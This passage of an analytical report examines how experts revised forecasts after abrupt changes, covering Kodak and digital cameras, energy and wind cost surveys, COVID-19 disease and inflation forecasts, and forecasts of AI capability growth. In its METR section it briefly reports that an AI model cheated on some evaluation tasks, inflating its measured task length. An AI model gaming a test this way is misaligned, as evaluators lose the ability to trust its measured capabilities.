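Broader evidence suggests that analysts misjudge ageing technology as well as leaving out what lies beyond their forecast horizon. Ma (2021), in *Technological Obsolescence*, used patent data to measure how obsolete each company's technology had become. Shares in companies with highly obsolete technology returned 7% a year less than those in companies with up-to-date technology. Ma attributes the gap to analysts systematically overestimating the obsolescent companies' future profits. If analysts had only left out the distant future, their profit forecasts would not have been biased in this way. Ma's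 measure covers technological ageing in general, so it is only indirect evidence about abrupt change.

Analysts may also have lacked a way to value the new products. In a Star Tribune interview, Benner asked how anyone would measure such new technologies or their markets. Analysts had decades of film sales and margins to put into a model, but almost no such data for digital cameras.

### Energy costs that fell faster than expected

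Forecasts of energy costs are easier to judge, because experts gave numbers and the costs were later observed. Researchers often collect the numbers through expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists estimate an unknown quantity and how uncertain it is. The main alternative is to extrapolate from past data with one of two simple rules. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, relates cost to the total amount ever produced:

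cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2^(−b), known as the learning rate. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, the cost instead falls by a fixed percentage every year.

The two rules often give similar forecasts, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) helps explain why. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by about 11% a year, so both rules give the same forecast as long as cumulative production keeps growing at that pace. If production speeds up, only Wright's law predicts a faster fall. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies by forecasting later costs from earlier data, and Wright's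 law did best.

Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon compared experts with such models in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They generated forecasts as of various past years and checked them against costs in 2019, at most ten years later. The six technologies were solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, nuclear power and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*).

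CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* found that experts' median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models' forecasts were also too high, but their medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five technologies. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were also much more likely to contain the actual cost. Experts' forecasts for 2030 generally had narrower ranges than the models', so experts appear to have been too confident as well as too pessimistic.

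Meng and colleagues do not conclude that models are better in general. Six technologies are a small sample, and their costs are correlated, so the five misses are not five independent pieces of evidence. The models also made errors, because the costs of almost every technology fell faster than past rates implied. Meng and colleagues think this probably reflects a structural change in the energy sector as policies and markets shifted. Experts who had followed the past trends exactly would have done better, but would still have been too pessimistic.

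*Clean technology cost projections*, published in October 2025, notes that many projections used in energy planning are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. It bases this on earlier studies and does not test the projections itself.

Experts may still know things that are not in cost data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, instead of estimating costs. The researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tried the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. That is encouraging, but the test was retrospective and covered only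 three technologies.

### Wind experts before and after a large miss

Two surveys of wind experts, in 2015 and 2020, offer a rare look at what experts believe after a large error. The first, *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, asked 163 specialists about the cost of electricity over the life of a typical project. They expected costs to fall by 24–30% between 2014 and 2030 across onshore, fixed offshore and floating offshore wind. Onshore costs had already fallen by 28–36% by 2019, about as much as, or more than, the experts had expected over the full sixteen years.

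*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports the follow-up survey of 140 experts. The table compares the record with the new forecasts. "Fixed offshore" means turbines that stand on the seabed.

| | Onshore | Fixed offshore |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in cost, 2014–2019 | 28–36% | 28–49% |
| Long-run learning rate before then | 10–20% | Costs were rising |
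| Learning rate, 2014–2019 | 35–46% | 14–33% |
| Learning rate implied by the 2020 forecasts, 2019–2035 | 13% | 14% |
| Forecast cost for 2050, compared with the 2015 survey | 43% lower | 54% lower |

The experts adjusted their forecasts for the lower costs but not for the faster decline. In both surveys, they expected costs to fall by roughly the same percentage from their level at the time. Suppose costs were 100 in 2014 and experts expected them to fall 40%, to 60, by 2050. Costs then dropped to 65 within five years. If experts still expect a 40% fall from there, their forecast for 2050 drops to 39, about a third lower than before, only because the starting point is lower.

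Whether this counts as falling back on a prior depends on which belief you mean. The 2050 forecasts changed a lot, but the implied learning rate for onshore wind stayed within its historical range, as if the latest five years had almost no weight. This resembles the economists who quickly abandon last quarter's forecast but still expect growth to return to its long-run average.

Low interest rates and cheap steel contributed to the fall, and the survey had asked respondents to ignore such factors, so the experts may have been right to treat it as a one-off. But Wiser and colleagues estimate that these factors account for perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind, a modest part of the gap. Competitive auctions also put pressure on prices, and turbines grew faster than the experts had foreseen. By 2019, 31% of the way from 2014 to 2030, turbine capacity had already achieved 44–48% of the growth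 expected for the whole period. Both of these causes could have continued after 2020.

The first survey also gave respondents a default figure for the 2014 cost, which they could change. Wiser and colleagues suspect that this figure acted as an anchor, and in 2020 they made everyone supply their own starting figure. This change could explain some of the difference in levels between the surveys. The panels were similar but not identical, so the results describe how opinion in the field moved, not how each person revised their estimates.

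### An ignored trend and a broken one

A forecaster can miss a technological change by ignoring a trend that continues or by trusting one that breaks. Solar power is the clearest example of the first mistake. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar had already achieved one. That is a fall of about 15% a year, and predicting it again for solar would only extend the previous decade's trend.

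The experts' prior about the trend was wrong. They expected the decline in costs to slow, although nothing in the earlier cost data required that. Their forecasts would have been better if they had given more weight to the past rate of decline rather than the latest price. Advice to hold to priors should therefore specify which prior. A trend can still end. Solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, a key material, had become much more expensive, and Gambhir warned that costs might eventually hit a floor.

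Extrapolating the old trend would have helped with solar, but for onshore wind it would have been about as inaccurate as the median expert, because costs began to fall two to four times as fast per doubling as they had before. For offshore wind, extrapolation would have been less accurate than the experts. Costs had risen from 2000 to 2014, so a trend line would probably have predicted further increases. The experts correctly predicted that costs would fall but underestimated how fast.

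Film sales, the usual measure, gave almost no warning of the shift to digital photography because they held up until 2001. An analyst could have forecast them well for years without seeing what would end the film business. The useful figures were the price and quality of digital cameras, a different product with a short and unimpressive record. Grace's example of aeroplanes and Atlantic crossings has the same structure.

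Vinokurova and Kapoor also describe an earlier case, office copiers. In the late 1950s, a Kodak manager estimated from the company's own use of one copier per 100 employees that the world would eventually have a million copiers. An executive at 3M expected a million by 1965, with $500 million a year in sales of paper and supplies. Both were thinking of small desktop machines that needed coated paper. In 1959 Xerox introduced a copier that used plain paper, and leased it to customers for a charge per copy. Supplies had made up about two-thirds of the copier market in 1957. By 1977, leases brought in more than 80% of the revenue in the American plain-paper copier market, so even an accurate forecast of coated-paper sales would have missed most of the business.

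The AI Impacts survey suggests that clear breaks of this kind are rare, so a forecaster who sees costs falling fast should first check whether they are following an old trend, which requires only past data. Recognising that a measure is no longer useful is different, because it requires knowledge of the rival technology that cost curves do not provide.

### Experts who were wrong together

Economists' forecasts diverge more in recessions, but the technology cases show little sign of a similar spread. From 1990 to 1996, no analyst at the five firms in Benner's study mentioned Kodak's DCS 100 digital camera. This doesn't show that their forecasts agreed, and they may have differed over Kodak's earnings, but they all overlooked the same product. Analysts did judge cable and phone companies differently, but that doesn't show that they disagreed with one another about the same company.

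The wind surveys are better evidence. Each expert gave a low-cost scenario, with only a 10% chance that costs would be lower. Costs then fell faster than the vast majority had predicted even in that scenario. Experts who judge their uncertainty well should still miss this way one time in ten, and onshore and offshore wind share enough causes that two misses are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Still, the error was large, and nearly all the experts erred in the same direction. Other forecasters did no better. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) describes virtually all forecasts from around 2015 as wrong.

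A shared prior can explain why the experts disagreed so little, since giving it more weight pulls their forecasts together. Suppose every expert starts out expecting costs to fall by 2% a year, and their readings of the latest evidence range from 4% to 12%. Their forecasts would range from 3% to 7% if they gave the prior a weight of 0.5, but only from 2.2% to 3% if they gave it a weight of 0.9. Wiser and colleagues also warn that experts may rely on the same studies and people and so fall into groupthink.

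The wind experts whose 2015 forecasts were more accurate had given lower cost estimates and wider ranges. For offshore wind, they also tended to belong to a group of leading experts that the researchers had picked in advance. Lower estimates were bound to score well once costs had plunged, just as people who habitually predict high inflation score well when inflation rises. The wider ranges are more interesting because they suggest that these experts took the chance of an abrupt change more seriously. By 2020, though, the leading experts' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else's.

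## What forecasters did during the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic left a much fuller record of forecasts than most changes in technology have. Epidemiologists and economists published numerical forecasts every week or quarter, and many of the outcomes were known soon afterwards. Disease forecasts were least reliable when the trend changed direction. Economists quickly revised their inflation forecasts for the current quarter but kept predicting that inflation would return to normal within a year.

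### Expert judgment in the first months

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of researchers who model infectious diseases, run from February to May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 each week. McAndrew and Reich pooled the experts' probability distributions with equal weight. In the first four surveys, the median of the pooled distribution for total reported US cases at the end of the week was 51% too low on average. In the other nine, the errors averaged out to 2.5% too high.

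Experts began to receive weekly feedback on their forecasts on March 9, and their accuracy improved afterwards. But the task also became easier as growth in the total number of reported cases slowed. The total roughly quadrupled in the last full week of March, from 33,404 to 139,061. By May it was growing much more slowly, so even a poor forecast of new cases would have produced a small percentage error in the total. The early underestimates could reflect reliance on a calmer past, but they could also reflect changes in testing. Tests were scarce at first, so reported cases could jump when testing expanded, even if the experts had judged the spread of the virus correctly.

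The experts' forecasts of deaths do not suggest that they fell back on experience with ordinary flu. In five surveys between March 16 and May 4, the pool's median forecast for American deaths by the end of 2020 ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. Even the lowest median was about four times the usual annual death toll from flu, though all were well below the actual count of 336,802. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pool gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

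Individual experts were often overconfident. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 lay people, nearly all of them in the second week of April 2020. Participants estimated four quantities for the end of the year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

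| | Experts' median | Lay median | Outcome | Experts' ranges that held the outcome | Lay ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

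The experts estimated the virus's fatality rate in Britain fairly well, with a median about 19% below the later estimate. Their median for infections was 37% too low. By April they had some data on fatality rates, but the number of infections depended on how governments and the public would behave over the next eight months.

Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media and included statisticians and clinicians as well as epidemiologists, so the results may not apply to the scientists who advise governments. Participants also gave a best guess before their range, which tends to keep the range close to the guess. The shortfall from 75% is large even with these limitations.

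In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, forecasters made the opposite error, overestimating deaths. Of seven published forecasts that Recchia and colleagues describe as best-case scenarios, four predicted more deaths than occurred. If disease experts always relied too much on periods without major outbreaks, they would have underestimated both outbreaks. They more consistently made the mistake of giving ranges that were too narrow.

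Pooling forecasts helps reduce overconfidence, because averaging narrow ranges centered on different values gives a wide range. All 13 of the 90% ranges for weekly cases in McAndrew and Reich's paper contained the outcome. But a pooled range can still be too narrow when the forecasters are wrong in the same direction. An early report on McAndrew and Reich's mid-March survey gave an 80% range of 7,061 to 24,180 cases by March 22, but the total was 33,404. For the following week, the outcome was higher than 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible.

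### Combined forecasts at turning points

From April 2020, dozens of teams sent weekly predictions to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran with a university laboratory. The hub combined them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. Most of the teams' predictions came from computer models, so any prior was an assumption built into a model, for example, that people would keep behaving as they did that week.

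Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, examined 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. They compared each model with a baseline that repeated the latest week's count and added a range based on past weekly changes. On a score that penalises both misses and wide ranges, an ensemble that combined individual models' forecasts had 39% less error than the baseline one to four weeks ahead. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time. It was seldom the best forecast, but ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of the outcomes it covered.

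The ensemble was much less reliable when deaths were changing fast. Cramer and colleagues looked separately at four waves and found that forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. In some of these waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes.

Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9.7 million forecasts and found that only seven teams beat the same kind of baseline at state level. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95% ranges contained the reported number of cases. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind.

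People who die of COVID-19 usually die some weeks after they test positive, so a modeller who sees cases rise can predict that deaths will rise too. Standard health data contain no similar early sign that cases are about to rise.

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, which covers 32 countries, also reports that changes in trend were particularly hard to predict. Human judgment may help most where data give little warning. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two studies, one of Germany and Poland and one of the UK, in which people forecast COVID-19 cases better than the models did, but the combined model forecasts were better for deaths.

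### Reliance on a prior or extrapolation?

The direction of the errors is some evidence of their cause. Suppose weekly deaths run 200, 400, 800, 800, 600 and 450. The table shows what four simple rules would predict for the next week at three points in this wave.

| | Rising | At the peak | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths this week | 400 | 800 | 600 |
| Deaths next week | 800 | 800 | 450 |
| Repeat this week's number | 400 | 800 | 600 |
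| Continue the latest growth rate | 800 | 1,600 | 450 |
| Average of those two forecasts | 600 | 1,200 | 525 |
| Move halfway to a long-run average of 200 | 300 | 500 | 400 |

A pull towards the long-run average makes the forecast too low at all three points. The American death forecasts were too high while deaths fell, so this pull probably wasn't the main problem. Repeating the latest number fits those errors better. Extrapolation produces a large overestimate at the peak. Lopez and colleagues found that teams most often made confident forecasts of rising cases when cases were about to peak. In Australia, *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that forecasts were too high at peaks and too low at the start of waves.

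The averaging rule produces both of these errors and also overestimates during the decline. It is the earlier weighting rule with w = 0.5, where the prior is no change and the signal is the latest growth rate. A forecaster can therefore rely on a prior and extrapolate at the same time. Such a forecaster underestimates during the rise by giving too much weight to "no change" and overestimates at the peak by giving too much to recent growth.

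The case forecasts fit the pattern less well. Most teams still predicted too few cases at the peak, but the most common kind of forecast overall either predicted stable cases or was too uncertain to show a direction. The models also differed greatly, so an average pattern may not describe any of them.

At longer horizons, the errors look more like reliance on a prior. Only two teams forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were about three to four times as large as at one week. Cramer and colleagues found that the biggest increase in error came from underprediction, because the models gave too low a probability to another rise. Only seven of the 28 death models and three of the 26 case models assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

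Cramer and colleagues warn against judging forecasts only on turning points, because a model that always predicts a sharp turn would do well on that test. Trends continue in most weeks, so a public health agency that acted on such a model's forecasts would often act unnecessarily.

### Economists in the spring of 2020

Economists had no recent precedent for a government shutting much of the economy, and their growth forecasts diverged sharply. In *Economic Uncertainty Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Altig, Baker and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of forecasts for growth one year ahead. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, this measure rose from 0.49 to 10.1 percentage points among British forecasters and from 0.32 to 2.74 among American ones.

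Disagreement rose too much to be explained by forecasters relying more on their differing long-run beliefs. That can't push disagreement above the spread of those beliefs, which Patton and Timmermann put at only 0.38 points for American growth. Forecasters must have differed mainly in how they interpreted the news, for example in how long they expected lockdowns to last and how fast they expected spending to recover.

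Some of the British figure may result from how growth is calculated. Suppose output was 100 before the pandemic and two economists agree that it will be 95 a year after the lockdown. If one thinks output fell to 75 during the lockdown and the other thinks it fell to 85, they will forecast growth of 27% and 12% over the year, even though they expect the same level of output at the end. British output fell by about 20% in the second quarter, and forecasters answered the survey in April, before they had the figures.

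Other measures of uncertainty rose much less. Firms' uncertainty about their own sales roughly doubled, and a statistical measure built from more than a hundred American economic series rose by 35%. Altig and colleagues explain that firms always face many risks of their own, so a shock to the whole economy adds proportionally less to their uncertainty. They consider disagreement a reasonable indicator of uncertainty about growth, but how much disagreement rose depends on what the survey asked.

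In *Economic forecasting in a pandemic*, Chow and Choy (2022) found that forecasters' own uncertainty about growth in Singapore broke from its earlier trend after the pandemic began, but their uncertainty and level of agreement about inflation barely changed. Chow and Choy take this as a sign that short-term inflation expectations were strongly anchored. The record is short, though, because the survey started collecting probability forecasts for inflation only in late 2017.

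### Did economists keep their inflation models?

Surveys rarely ask economists which model they use, so Clements (2024), in *Survey respondents' inflation forecasts and the COVID period*, inferred one for each forecaster from that person's answers. The starting point is the Phillips curve, the idea that inflation tends to be higher when unemployment is low. For each member of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, Clements estimated

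inflation forecast = constant + b × forecast for the quarter before + f × forecast for the quarter after + g × unemployment forecast + unexplained part

A forecaster who believes in the Phillips curve should have a negative g. Clements estimated the equation on surveys up to the end of 2019, using forecasters who had answered at least 20 of those surveys and at least four of the 12 surveys in 2020–22.

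To measure how closely forecasters adhered to their old models, Clements compared each person's reported forecasts with those the model implied. Clements then divided the typical gap in 2020–22 by the typical gap before 2020. A ratio of 1 means the old model described the forecaster as well as it used to. Since any model may fit worse on new data, Clements repeated the calculation for 2017–19, using models estimated up to 2016.

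The table shows the median ratio across forecasters. The last two columns compare their errors with those of a simple forecast, the average inflation rate over the previous four quarters. A figure above 1 in these columns means the simple forecast was more accurate.

| Quarters ahead | Gap from own model, 2017–19 | Gap from own model, 2020–22 | Error compared with simple forecast, 2017–19 | Error compared with simple forecast, 2020–22 |
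|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.42 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.35 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

Forecasters moved away from their old models at every horizon, but most clearly at the shortest. Compared with 2017–19, the ratio more than doubled for forecasts of the current quarter and rose by about half for forecasts three quarters ahead. Forecasters may still have believed in the Phillips curve, because an economist who sees shops closing and petrol prices collapsing can keep the model and adjust its forecast for that quarter.

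The timing supports this reading. Median current-quarter forecasts departed clearly from the models in the second and third quarters of 2020, when prices fell and then rebounded. The forecasters predicted the fall and part of the rebound, and did much better than either their models or the simple forecast. After that, their forecasts were not much better than the alternatives. In the second quarter of 2021, inflation ran at an annual rate of a little over 8%, while the median forecast for that quarter was a little over 3%.

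The median forecast for three quarters ahead stayed near 2% throughout 2020–22 and missed the surge in inflation. One and two quarters ahead, forecasters' typical errors were about 10% larger than those of the simple forecast, which rose automatically as high inflation entered the four-quarter average. Three quarters ahead, the errors were similar because the simple forecast was also slow to catch up.

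Clements also found that forecasters who had closely followed a Phillips curve before 2020 tended to stay closer to it afterwards, and concluded that most did not radically change how they forecast. The same link appears in 2017–19, which weakens this evidence. When Clements used a simpler equation that left out the forecast for the following quarter, the link was statistically clear only for forecasts of the current quarter.

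The measure of adherence has another weakness at longer horizons. The equation predicts each forecast partly from the same person's forecasts for the quarters on either side. If an economist raised every forecast from 2% to 5%, the equation's predictions would rise too, and the economist would still seem to be following the model. The close match three quarters ahead is therefore poor evidence that forecasters relied on a prior. The better evidence is that their forecasts stayed near 2% while inflation rose far above it.

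### Slow revisions as inflation rose

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made similar errors for many countries. *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (Koch and Noureldin, 2023) found that the IMF's forecasts underpredicted inflation by about 1.8 percentage points on average from early 2021 to the third quarter of 2022. Typical errors were 2.5 times as large for 2021 as in 2010–19, and five times as large for 2022. Full-year figures for 2022 weren't yet available, so Koch and Noureldin used the change in the forecast between January and October instead.

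The IMF raised its forecasts repeatedly, but not by enough. Koch and Noureldin tested the revisions and found them too slow, a pattern called information rigidity that Coibion and Gorodnichenko also measured in private forecasts. Errors also tended to be larger for countries where the IMF revised more slowly.

Slow revision explains only part of the errors. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and drove up food and energy prices, which no forecaster could have fully allowed for that January. A series of unexpected shocks in the same direction can also make sensible revisions look too small. But the errors began well before the invasion, and some of the relevant information was available early. Among advanced economies, the IMF underpredicted 2021 inflation excluding food and energy by more in countries that had announced larger stimulus packages in 2020. Koch and Noureldin caution that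 this result depends on Australia, Canada, the UK and the US.

American forecasters disagreed more about inflation as it rose in 2021, then moved closer together late in the year. *Who Saw It Coming* (Stevanović, 2026) reports that the gap between the top and bottom quarters of professional forecasts widened from 1.39 points in February to 2.27 in August, then narrowed to 1.25 by November. Stevanović suggests that forecasters updated at different speeds because they gave the news different weights. They may have agreed more in November partly because most of the year's price data had arrived.

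People's forecasts also depended on which past they had in mind. In February 2021, Americans over 60 typically expected inflation of 4% over the next year, compared with 3% for those under 40. By the middle of the year, the older group expected nearly 6%, while the younger group stayed below 5%. Stevanović attributes the difference to memories of the 1970s. Older people's forecasts were already about half a point higher before the pandemic, so habit explains part of why they were more accurate. But the gap grew to nearly two points at its peak, which habit alone would not produce.

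Forecasters can also build the experience of the 1970s into a statistical model. When Stevanović added the size of a standard model's errors from 1978–79 to its forecast, the model predicted average inflation of 6.83% for 2021, and the outcome was 6.93%. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Stevanović chose the comparison after the surge. A forecaster in December 2020 could instead have chosen the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, when inflation stayed low. Stevanović argues that supply problems, rising commodity prices and loose monetary policy already suggested a comparison with the 1970s.

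### The near term and the year ahead

Economists thus responded to the news mainly in their short-horizon inflation forecasts. This is consistent with accepting that prices were rising but expecting the effect to fade. It also fits Sheng and Wallen's finding that forecasters tend to wait for clearer news when forecasting further ahead. Expecting inflation to return to about 2% had been sound for decades, but it became harder to defend as high readings continued, and the IMF's later forecasts implied a slower return to normal.

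The forecast horizon alone can't explain the pattern, because economists' year-ahead growth forecasts changed dramatically in 2020. Central banks had kept inflation close to a target for a generation, while growth had no such target. Forecasters may have given the inflation target more weight than the news. If so, the split between near and distant forecasts should be largest for quantities that an institution has long kept stable.

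That is a guess from one short episode. Each person in Clements's study made at most 12 forecasts for the current quarter and nine for three quarters ahead. The longer forecasts overlap, so a single surge in prices made several of them wrong at once. Clements calls the period "singular" and advises caution in generalising from it. Had inflation fallen back in the summer of 2021, the same 2% forecasts would have been more accurate than the simple forecast, which would have been too high.

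## How far AI forecasters have revised their views

AI forecasters have a much shorter record than economists or epidemiologists. Most of their forecasts concern 2030 or later, and few surveys have asked the same people the same question twice. Where outcomes are known, forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests with clear answers. Their views on how AI will change society have shifted only a little, and few outcomes are available yet to judge those views by.

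### Benchmarks that rose faster than expected

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

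LEAP's panelists later made a similar error about programming. In November and December 2025 they forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult coding problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

The score is thin evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks, because it represents only five correct answers out of 15. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post points out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. The forecasting question also counts the highest score so far, so one lucky result is enough to settle it. The median expert's forecast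 was too low, but the score is only a rough measure of the error.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 found the median mostly on target, and some people expected more progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen fairly strong arguments that by August 2025 AI systems might complete half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours. GPT-5, released that month, had that success rate on tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than usual that year, but without a very large jump.

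### What changed in nine months

The best evidence on revision comes from the first question LEAP repeated, which it asked in mid-2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels.

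The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times, 264 of them experts or superforecasters.

| | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level raises a panelist's expected level by 0.20, so the typical expert's revision was modest. Superforecasters started lower but moved about twice as far, which halved the gap between the two groups.

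The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 74% who stayed within one level overstates how stable opinion was, because one level is a wide band. Someone who moved from the public's average in 2025 to the experts' average would still count as having stayed. Another 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. If those shares apply to the 264, about 40 people rose that far and 29 fell that far. That split could easily arise by chance if people answered a vague question a little differently nine months later.

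The evidence of a shift is clearer in the level that each person considered most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

Experts became only slightly more confident of an extreme outcome. Murphy and colleagues report that experts in the first survey gave AI an average chance of 32% of reaching level 9 or above. In the second survey, the average was 35%. The two samples differ slightly, so the change may be smaller or larger than three points. Experts seem to have mostly revised their view of AI from "important" to "very important", with little movement towards expecting a transformation on the scale of agriculture.

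### Task lengths in the near and the far future

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people doing software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 80% task length is the human time at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this length reflects how hard the tasks are for people, not how long a model can work unattended.

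In the same spring 2026 survey, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest 80% task length that METR would report by the end of the year. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5.

The median expert in effect predicted one doubling every 216 days, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18 doublings and the year had 255 days left. Greenblatt put the long-run doubling time at about 210 days and the doubling time during 2025 at about 135. Those figures are for 50% task lengths, but METR finds very similar trends for both measures. The table starts from 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. The first two rows extrapolate past trends, and the last two give the panelists' forecasts.

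| | Days to double | Task length at the end of 2026 | When it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 | 3.5 hours | September 2027 |
| Pace of 2025 | 135 | 5.6 hours | March 2027 |
| Median expert | 216 | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Median superforecaster | 209 | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

For the rest of 2026, both groups predicted almost exactly the long-run trend and gave the faster growth of 2025 almost no weight. The wind experts had done much the same in 2020, when they adjusted to lower costs but expected the old learning rate to return. LEAP's experts expected growth to slow sharply after 2026. They predicted that task lengths would rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in the middle of 2030, which means doubling about once every three years.

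The panelists may have had good reasons for their forecasts. The 8-hour question asks about tasks that take eight hours "or more", which some may have read as a harder test. Exponential trends do end. The medians for the two questions may also come from different people. But METR had seen no sign of a slowdown in its data, so the slowdown came from the panelists' own expectations rather than the trend.

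On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% task length of 3 hours 6 minutes. About 84% of the increase the median expert had expected by December had already happened. If task lengths had then kept doubling every 135 days, they would have reached 8 hours in early November 2026.

It is hard to establish whether they did, because the measurements became less reliable as models improved. METR warns that its older set of tasks is unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. The model's task length was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating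 as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

The rate of growth is more reliable than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make every task length too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours could then be anything from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. Such an error would change the 1.5-hour starting point by the same factor, so the record would still have doubled.

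METR published new measurements on November 20, using longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially.

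In January 2026, when the best model could complete five-hour tasks about half the time, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative, but warned that the uncertainty around the new figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under the weighting rule, a range that wide should limit how far one result moves a forecast. But Cotra had already allowed for faster growth than the long-run trend, and the result was still higher than the forecast implied.

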